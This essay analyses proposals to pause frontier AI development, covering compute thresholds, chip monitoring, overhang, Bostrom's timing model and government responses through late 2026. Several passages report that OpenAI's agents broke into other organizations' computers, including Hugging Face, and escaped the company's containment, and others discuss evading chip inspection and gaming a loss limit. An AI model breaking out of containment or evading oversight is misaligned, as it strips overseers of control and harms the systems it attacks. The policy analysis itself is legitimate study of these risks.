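The bigger difficulty is that a complete shutdown would cut off chatbots, coding tools and every business that depends on them, so the pressure to end it would grow each week. An eighteen-month shutdown, which the two-year example requires even if research starts now, is hard to imagine unless the public was already terrified. Governments would more likely keep some chips running for customers and restrict the connections between those chips. That would need more inspection than a shutdown, but far less than checking the contents of every training run, and it would make a long pause much easier to bear.

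Switching off declared chips does not stop anyone from using undeclared ones. A crude pause could probably hold for a year or two if hidden projects were small and their methods did not improve much after the pause began. Whether a small project is dangerous depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs.

### Strong models from less computing power

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of the models below that threshold set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms and concludes that training compute is no longer a good enough measure of what a model can do.

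Under many rules, oversight begins at 10^26 FLOPs of training compute. Anthropic described this figure as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish now says this threshold alone could miss fairly capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, though his belief also flatters the company.

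A lower compute threshold solves much of the problem for companies that report honestly. A regulator can set it at 10^25 operations, as Sanders and Casar's bill does, and lower it again as methods improve. A hidden project is harder to deal with, because a tenfold lower threshold means a forbidden run needs only a tenth of the computation, which makes it easier to conceal. With 5,000 chips, a run that reaches the threshold takes about 23 days instead of 230.

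Some researchers would rather limit the results of training than its inputs. One result they could limit is pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, which falls as models get better at predicting text. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed in November that developers agree not to go below certain levels until they can understand and monitor their models better. Better methods do lower loss, and it has been falling fast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that across 13 OpenAI models, a logarithmic version of the measure has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

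Yet loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning (later training by reward), as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own dangers.

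A company could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that it is surely possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it might stay within the limit on loss. They still think the limit would be better than nothing, alongside other measures.

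Kaplan's figures weaken the case for limits on single training runs more than the case for limits on chips in general. Researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and McCandlish agrees that computing power is still an important foundation for AI development. Switching off most of the world's AI chips would therefore slow progress in algorithms as well as training, though people would keep the algorithms they already had.

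The day after Kaplan's disclosure, backslashN (2026) wrote in a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform*, that it was "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring chips. *Plan A* would have companies publish their new methods, on the assumption that inspectors watch every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If strong models need fewer chips than the plan's designers thought, inspectors may soon miss some of those groups. Another participant concluded that secret projects are easier than *Plan A* assumed, so a pause can't last as long.

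Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan's statement covered most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods discovered since would reduce this to 10^26. If so, a hidden site with 5,000 chips could match it in about 230 days. If methods then kept improving threefold each year, as the estimate in MIRI's draft agreement assumes, after two years the same site would need less than a month.

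A pause would slow that improvement, and companies could slow its spread by keeping their discoveries secret. But each government would then know less about what the other country's researchers had found and have more reason to suspect they were still working.

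## What a pause would gain and when to use it

A government that knew how to enforce a pause would still have to decide what to use the time for. When Bernie Sanders took his proposal to Fox News in September 2026, he did not say how long the pause would last or what would allow development to restart (The Rundown, *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News*, 2026). The bill he introduced later that month set only administrative conditions for resuming development.

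When to pause also depends on what the pause is for. Some research requires studying stronger models, so a pause meant to give that research more time can come too early. For other research, an extra year is equally useful early or late.

### Uses for the time

| Work | Does it need stronger models? | How people could tell it was finished |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, regulators and public debate | No | Rules are in force and inspectors are at work |
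| Ways to verify an agreement | No | Hired attackers can't fool the devices |
| Protecting models and research secrets from theft | No | Hired attackers can't steal them |
| Securing computer systems and biology labs | Partly, since AI finds many of the flaws | There is no clear end point |
| Alignment research | Probably, for some problems | Nobody agrees |

Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* says a slowdown could allow time for work on laboratory security and alignment, but adds that nobody really knows which precautions would be enough.

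Paul Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, as Patel (2026) summarizes in *Paul Christiano*. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Companies could do this security work without a pause, but their models would keep getting more dangerous in the meantime.

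Alignment is the hardest case. Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson, who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, sees "little reason to think we are close to dramatic gains" in controlling AI, which would make a pause for that purpose look pointless. A reader replied that time would help even without new insights, because companies in a hurry make careless mistakes, and guessed that such mistakes account for nearly half the risk of an unregulated race. The July attack on Hugging Face supports the reader's point, since OpenAI could have avoided the impossible exercises and noticed its agents' behavior sooner without a scientific breakthrough.

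### Was 2023 too early?

Amodei wrote in September that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or hacking. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable.

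He is right that nobody in 2023 could have studied how a thousand agents conspire. But Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *We're not ready* (2023) that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models they had. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI, so he had little to gain from saying this.

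Advocates of a pause also answer that laws, verification and public debate needed those years regardless of what the models could do. If engineers had started on secure devices for AI chips in March 2023 and taken three years, the devices would have been ready before the July attack. But that work could have begun without a pause in training, so the argument mainly supports having started preparations in 2023.

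If companies had paused for six months in 2023 and not caught up afterward, governments would now have up to six more months before AI automates AI research. Amodei himself counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down, and that benefit didn't depend on how capable models were in 2023.

The better objection is that people would have wasted the time. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) quotes the worry that "if we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake". That worry was more convincing in 2023, when few people had seen AI do anything alarming. Since July 2026 legislators have had an actual attack to investigate, though many of them still know little about it.

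### "Pause to do what?"

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast on which Christiano spoke, writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030. He still opposed Sanders's call for an immediate pause. Sanders had quoted Patel's description of the July agents to support the call, and Patel replied that pausing now "would increase the risk of AI takeover". He then asked, "Pause to do what?", according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026).

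Patel would support a pause if it were used to make sure that the AIs about to start an intelligence explosion are "well monitored, robustly aligned, and capable enough to align their successors". But he warned that a global pause would be hard to sustain, and that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating in the meantime.

To get from there to a higher risk of takeover, the argument needs roughly these steps:

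1. Nobody has a clear task that a pause today would let them finish.
2. The pause breaks down at some point.
3. Until then, companies keep adding chips.
4. When training resumes, companies use those chips at once, and AI improves much faster than it would have otherwise.
5. People therefore get less time with models just short of dangerous, which are the most useful ones to study.

The accumulated chips and ideas are called an overhang. How much they matter depends on what the pause covers.

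### How an overhang builds up

A training run's effective computing power is the computing power available for it multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If, for illustration, computing power doubles and methods become three times as efficient each year, effective computing power grows sixfold in one year and 36-fold in two. If AI becomes dangerous at 1,000 times today's level, reaching that level would take about 3.9 years.

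If governments ban large training runs for two years, while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods in small experiments, a company can train a model at 36 times today's level as soon as the ban ends. It would have reached that level by then without the ban, so dangerous AI still arrives after 3.9 years. The ban prevents any harm from the models that would have been trained in between, but it also keeps researchers from learning from them.

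The table assumes that sixfold yearly growth returns after two years, so the result changes if governments also stop research or the growth in chips.

| What stops for two years | Jump when training resumes | Delay to dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 36-fold | None |
| Large training runs and growth in chips | 9-fold | 9 months |
| Large training runs and research | 4-fold | 15 months |
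| All three | None | 24 months |

Lifland estimates that delaying pretraining would gain very little, which is close to the first row of the table. A ban that also covered most experiments would fall further down.

Nora Belrose made overhang a central objection to a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She argued that people learn to make AI safe through feedback from real systems, so a gradual rise in capabilities is safer than a sudden one. She also argued that a pause would eventually end, and capabilities would then rise suddenly.

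One participant in the debate partly agreed, saying that progress might partially catch up with the old trend after a temporary slowdown, so that powerful AI would arrive later but the most critical period would be shorter. Another thought the jump would be smaller than Belrose feared, because chip prices were not limiting the largest training runs. Companies could have afforded a billion-dollar run by then, but nobody had done one. A third said that a pause would be useful only if governments used it to build institutions that would reduce the risk after it ended.

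Such institutions could also control the restart. If a regulator limited each new model to about two and a half times the scale of the last, and required three months of study between models, companies would need four steps and a year to use up a 36-fold overhang. Researchers would get to study most of the intermediate models they had missed. This works only if the regulator can still enforce limits when the pause ends, which is unlikely if the pause ended because enforcement collapsed.

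### Where Patel's argument is weak

Patel's two warnings are both reasonable, but each makes the other less serious. A pause that breaks down quickly leaves little overhang. After six months, the jump in the example is about 2.4-fold, comparable to an ordinary new generation of models. Chips can pile up for years only if governments keep the pause going for years, which would also give them time to make use of it.

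His point about accumulating infrastructure is also weaker against Sanders than against most advocates of a pause, because Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on new data centers. The moratorium would limit growth in the number of AI chips in the United States, though chip factories could sell to other countries.

It is fair to demand that a pause have a purpose, and Christiano has since proposed a task that companies could start today. For Patel's own purpose, the pause would come just before an intelligence explosion, when AI is strong enough to help align its successors. That could be the most productive moment, but someone would have to recognize it, and METR's findings suggest that it may be close.

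In December, Patel backed a more modest rule. He likes Amodei's waiting period but wants it to start only when a company releases the model to the public (Yedidia, 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*). Release is risky because users may trick the model into doing harm. But Patel thinks that using the model to build stronger AI is riskier, and that a company unwilling to take the smaller risk shouldn't take the larger one. Repeated short waits would also leave a smaller overhang each time than one long halt.

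### Stopping or slowing down

Leicht would rather slow AI down than halt it and resume from a worse position. Leicht argues that slower progress gives defenders time to react and might even benefit the industry by making a harsh crackdown less likely.

The example supports him if the danger is far away. If governments can restrain both chips and research, halving the rate of progress for four years delays dangerous AI by two years, as much as a complete two-year stop would, and researchers can study models at every level along the way. But if AI becomes dangerous at only six times today's level, which it would otherwise reach in a year, the complete stop would delay that until year three and the slowdown only until year two. People with the shortest timelines therefore have a good reason to prefer a stop.

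Some opponents of a pause fear that development would never restart. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which a pause would destroy, probably causing an "AI winter". This is nearly the opposite of the overhang objection, and the two outcomes can't both happen in full. If investors flee, companies stop buying chips, and there is much less to fear from a restart.

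Matthew Barnett worried in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that governments might write an indefinite pause into law. Katja Grace, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), thinks the chance of an extremely long stop is low. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She seems to be right about the low chance as long as AI remains profitable and several countries want it, though a terrifying accident could change how people feel about restarting.

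### If a pause can be used only once

A pause is expensive and uses up political goodwill, so governments may manage only one. Bostrom warns that if people decide an early pause was pointless, they may refuse a later one. If governments get only one pause, the best time for it would be shortly before the danger arises. But nobody knows when that is, and a government that waits too long gets no benefit from pausing.

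Let h be the chance that dangerous AI arrives in the next three months, and g the rate at which the value of a pause grows over those months as models become more informative. If arrival makes a pause worthless, waiting another three months makes sense only if

(1 − h)(1 + g) > 1

Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year. Spread evenly, that is about 10% every three months, so waiting is justified only if the value of a pause grows by at least about 11% a quarter. In the November debate on Patel's podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, and the economist Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. By the same method, Kokotajlo should wait only if the value grows by at least 9% a quarter, and Erdil only if it grows by at least 3%. They could therefore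 disagree about when to start a pause even if they agreed on its purpose.

The formula undervalues waiting if a late pause would still do some good. It also assumes that a pause can't be repeated, which the history of nuclear testing gives some reason to doubt. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within about two months had carried out dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. This was the kind of overhang Patel fears, yet less than two years later the three countries signed the 1963 test ban.

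A single company could also try a pause more than once. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company stop training frontier models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its competitors don't follow. The company would lose some of its lead but keep its researchers, who would have useful work during the pause.

### Bostrom's case for arriving fast and pausing late

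The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make superintelligence a subject of serious study. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people alive today should want it to arrive. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure aging and disease. He therefore compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

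In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, they stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live for about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone. Building it now then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would drop to 33%.

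Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. A simplified version shows the tradeoff. His model gives everyone a one-in-40 chance of dying each year from ordinary causes, so a person who waits a year has a 97.5% chance of surviving until then. If the risk is p and safety work reduces it by a fraction g each year, another year's wait is worthwhile if

0.975 × (1 − (1 − g)p) > 1 − p

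Starting from a 50% risk, this gives the following delays in whole years.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Wait until risk falls below | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | None |
| 10% | 20% | 9 years |
| 50% | 5% | 4 years |
| 90% | 3% | 2 years |

Waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths if safety work is very slow, and it doesn't need to last long if the work is very fast. Bostrom's full model has the same pattern, and the best delay in it is usually less than ten years. People should wait longer if they care less about the distant future or are reluctant to gamble the life they have. Old and sick people should generally want superintelligence sooner.

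His most influential result is that, under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before putting it to full use. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study its predecessors. Once they have the real system, he expects a "safety windfall": very rapid progress in safety research for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In some cases, speeding up to reach the windfall sooner is worthwhile. Jack Clark of Anthropic concludes from this that a pause might make sense only "at the very end of the exponential" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

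### What the model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, writes that whether he reaches 65 depends more on Amodei than on almost anyone else. He and Bostrom both want to live longer, but Häggström thinks building superintelligence is much more likely to kill people than Bostrom does.

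The model also counts only people who are already alive. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside the question of what would minimize the risk to humanity's whole future. He told a reader there that he wouldn't call the narrower view correct or endorse it all things considered (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comments). Whether future people count greatly affects how long a delay could be justified. Two decades earlier, as Barnett recalls, Bostrom had concluded that if future generations count equally, a delay of more than 10 million years could be worth it to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

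Even for people alive today, the model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Its one-in-40 annual chance of dying would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of the population. At that death rate, the nine-year delay in the table becomes about 19 years. The right answer is somewhere between nine and 19 years, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

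The same figures allow a rough test of a one-year pause. If superintelligence would have ended all deaths the day it arrived, the pause would lead to 62 million deaths. It would save more lives than that, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.8 percentage points. The pause would probably lead to fewer deaths than this, since new treatments would still need trials and people would keep using the AI they had. A commenter on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* expects economic growth to rise above 5% a year even if AI never became more intelligent than it is in 2027.

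Bostrom admits that an effective treatment for aging would lengthen the best delay, perhaps to 50 years, but he does not estimate how likely such a treatment is. The omission is odd because today's models might help researchers find one without superintelligence.

The late pause is the most fragile part of the plan. Whoever reaches AGI would have to hold it back for months while competitors were close behind, and the system would have to stay contained while researchers studied it. Bostrom considers a doubling of the general death rate during the wait, but an escape could be far worse. In July, OpenAI couldn't contain agents much weaker than AGI. A company that hurried toward the safety windfall might lose control of its system before researchers could learn from it.

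In one of Bostrom's later models, researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth, instead of fixing a launch date. They launch soon if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Governments could use repeated tests in the same way to decide when to begin a pause, as in the treaty proposals that rely on safety institutes to judge the danger. The tests in Bostrom's model can usually distinguish a terrible system from a tolerable one, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

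## How governments answered, 2023 to 2026

By early December 2026, after more than three and a half years of calls for a pause, no government had ordered one. Governments had published principles, held summits, collected promises from companies and passed a few laws. How quickly they did so gives some idea of how long a decision to pause would take, which is D in the condition for enforcing a pause in time.

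### First answers to the open letter

The British government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023, as the open letter was making headlines. It proposed no new regulator and no immediate law, and asked existing regulators to apply five general principles to AI. Ministers had written the paper without the letter in mind, but they didn't change course afterward. In October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The letter's signatories had treated the same lack of understanding as a reason for companies to stop.

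On 30 March, UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, cited the letter's call for a pause and urged all governments to carry out its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Its 193 member states had adopted the recommendation in 2021. It covers matters such as privacy, discrimination and human oversight, but doesn't limit the training of models.

Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act gave the most direct reply. On 17 April they wrote that they disagreed with the letter's more alarmist claims but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They didn't endorse the pause. They asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a world summit on AI, and promised to add rules for the most powerful general models to the Act.

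Britain hosted an AI summit in November 2023, and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act, a company that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model generally has to assess and reduce the model's large-scale risks and report serious incidents, but it can still train as large a model as it likes.

### Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in the country. The authority relied on privacy law, though the timing makes the order easy to mistake for a response to the open letter. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training, didn't inform the people concerned and didn't check users' ages. ChatGPT had also leaked some users' data on 20 March. OpenAI added privacy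 notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data, and the service returned on 28 April.

The order had no visible effect on OpenAI's development of new models. But the authority acted within ten days of the leak because it already had the power to do so. A government that wants to be able to pause AI quickly would have to give some agency the necessary power in advance, as Amodei's proposed law would.

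### Biden's promises and Trump's repeal

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined in September. The companies promised to have their models tested before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks. Most of these promises covered only models more powerful than the best available at the time. The open letter had asked for a six-month pause on training models above a similar threshold, whereas the companies agreed to test them.

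Biden's executive order of 30 October went further. It told companies to notify the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. No company was known to have trained a model with that much computation, so the order would not have slowed anyone at first. But it would have given officials a list of the largest training runs and clusters, which they would need to enforce a pause.

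President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Congress had never written the order's requirements into law. A president can act much faster than a legislature, but a pause that has to outlast an election needs a firmer legal basis than an executive order.

### From Bletchley to Paris

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on AI's dangers. Governments then set up safety institutes to test models and commissioned an international scientific report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. The institutes could later help decide when a pause is necessary, but no government gave its institute the power to order one.

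The nearest thing to an agreed pause came six months later in Seoul. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This was a conditional pause on paper, but each company would set its own level and judge whether a model had reached it, and no government could punish a company that carried on.

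The mood had changed by the Paris summit of February 2025. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, although it did not limit AI development. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

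Competition was part of the reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model three weeks before the summit, and Trump had called it a wake-up call for American industry. In July 2025 his administration titled its *2025 AI Action Plan* "Winning the Race". In the plan, Trump predicted that breakthroughs in fields such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

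### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down completely. Bengio, Hinton and Musk supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

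Newsom's point about smaller models has held up fairly well, given how much developers can now achieve with less computing power. But it was an argument for covering more models, which he didn't ask for. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which dropped the shutdown requirement. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. The state can fine a company that breaks the law but cannot stop it from training or releasing a model.

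### What Trump and Vance said in September 2026

Two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Trump wrote on his social network that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Forlini also reports that Trump called Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage and put him on speaker. "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," Trump told the audience.

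TechRadar reported Vance's response under the headline *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The article criticizes the company leaders who had endorsed a slowdown for not saying which of their models it would delay. None had done so by mid-September, though Anthropic later put off a training run. If the companies really were asking for regulation, the administration turned them down. At the end of September, Vance praised its preference for working with them instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

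### World leaders at the UN

Other governments were more alarmed. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of leaders who published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They cited AI systems that had broken into real computer systems, and warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access.
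2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help all regions get access to expertise.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, support verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders did not ask for a pause. Testing before deployment would not stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally. The third request is more ambitious because it includes verification and an agreed trigger, two of the main components of a conditional moratorium, but it would require governments only to meet when a model crossed the threshold.

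Aguirre credited 22 countries with the call, but the 22 names on the original list represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the total at 21 countries and the Commission by the next day. The original signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States and China, where the leading companies are, or Britain and France, which hosted the 2023 and 2025 summits.

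The same day, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" on 22 September, in his last address to world leaders as secretary-general. Macron pressed for stronger controls, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

On 23 September, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council, the only UN body that can issue binding orders to all member states, as it did when it ordered Iraq to disarm in 1991. The three asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. A binding order to stop AI development would have had no chance, because the United States and China can each veto Council orders.

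Aguirre welcomed the week's speeches but wanted governments to license AI systems before companies develop them, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, and close their markets to companies that don't meet basic safety requirements. The last idea is the most useful for the countries that signed the call. They can't stop a training run in California, but they can stop the company from selling the resulting system to their citizens. Together, especially through the EU, they are a large enough market for that to matter.

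### Trump, Xi and the hotline

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit later that week, and the two governments had a deal by 25 September.

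*US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) summarizes a White House announcement that the two governments would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. Trump said beforehand that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". Xi said AI should always stay under human control.

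China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel and the November dialogue in a one-page statement with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Neither government announced any limit on development. The article describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such working groups could keep future problems from escalating.

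Progress since then has been slow. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported that Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). But as of 17 November, more than seven weeks after the deal, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

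Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific Rim countries. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks. Trump opposed global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI, but agreed that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

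A hotline can come shortly before a real limit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up theirs in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the nuclear test ban, but they had already been negotiating about tests for years. The United States and China have announced no talks about limiting AI. An AI hotline also helps only if the country with the problem knows about the problem, and in July OpenAI was slow to notice an attack by its own agents.

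### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short safety agreement. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training frontier models should establish:

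1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator** assesses the controls independently.
4. **A committee of independent board members** receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

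The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

None of the four layers involves a pause. If the auditor finds a serious fault, the board committee must make sure the company fixes it, but the company can keep training in the meantime. The accord does not prohibit building any model, however dangerous, so in that respect it is weaker than the promises companies made in Seoul.

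The accord is stronger in other ways. Controls that apply during training can catch problems that a pre-release test would miss, and an auditor who reports to the board is harder for managers to ignore. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's agents first broke into other organizations' computers. The third and fourth layers are meant to prevent this kind of failure, but they depend on auditors and board members being truly independent.

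Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that those involved disagreed about what they had achieved. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Every signatory except xAI had already made voluntary promises to Biden in 2023, so after three years of rapid progress in AI, the federal government was still using much the same tool.

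Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", and asked Congress to put the new term into law. If Congress agrees, the term will cover ordinary chatbots, and anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence will have to specify that the ban is narrower.

On 9 November in Paris, governments, researchers and leading AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, as Teige (2026) reports in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*.

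### How long governments took

The table shows how long each response came after the request or event that most plausibly prompted it. The starting points are partly a matter of judgment, because officials had begun some of this work earlier.

| Response | Starting point | Time taken | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | Bessent's proposal, September 2026 | 5 days to agree | No |
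| Italy's order against ChatGPT | Data leak, March 2023 | 10 days | Yes, under an existing law |
| White House accord | Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | 17 days | No |
| US voluntary commitments | Open letter, March 2023 | 4 months | No |
| Bletchley summit | European lawmakers' request, April 2023 | 6½ months | No |
| Biden's executive order | Open letter, March 2023 | 7 months | Yes, until January 2025 |
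| California's SB 53 | Introduction of SB 1047, February 2024 | 23 months to take effect | Yes |
| EU rules for general models | European lawmakers' promise, April 2023 | 27 months to apply | Yes |

Governments can agree on a promise within days, but the two new laws took about two years. The EU took that long even though its lawmakers were amending an existing bill. US federal legislation has moved no faster. Congress had not enacted the White House's *National Policy Framework for AI* (2026) by July. All these measures were much less drastic than a pause. If dangerous AI is two years away, a pause that depends on a new law passed at the usual speed will come too late.

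Frightened governments can move much faster. In March 2020, many closed large parts of their economies within weeks because of Covid-19. The attack on Hugging Face was a smaller shock, but within ten weeks of OpenAI admitting responsibility, the attack had helped produce the accord, the hotline and the leaders' call, none of which is binding. It would probably take a worse incident to speed up legislation, since this one frightened people enough to act but not enough to pass a law.

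The United States, however, has slowed AI development in China while letting its own companies continue. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, using powers it already had, and it tightened the rules a year later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and had never been money. Nobody knows how much faster Chinese companies would have advanced without the controls, but this is probably the largest slowdown any government has imposed on AI.

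### Do officials doubt that powerful AI is near?

One explanation for the lack of a pause is that people in government don't believe the short forecasts, and so see no reason to stop. This fits the early record well. On 30 March 2023, a reporter at a White House briefing read out Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die, and the press secretary laughed and remarked on the reporter's delivery. In August 2025, Sacks wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had proved wrong.

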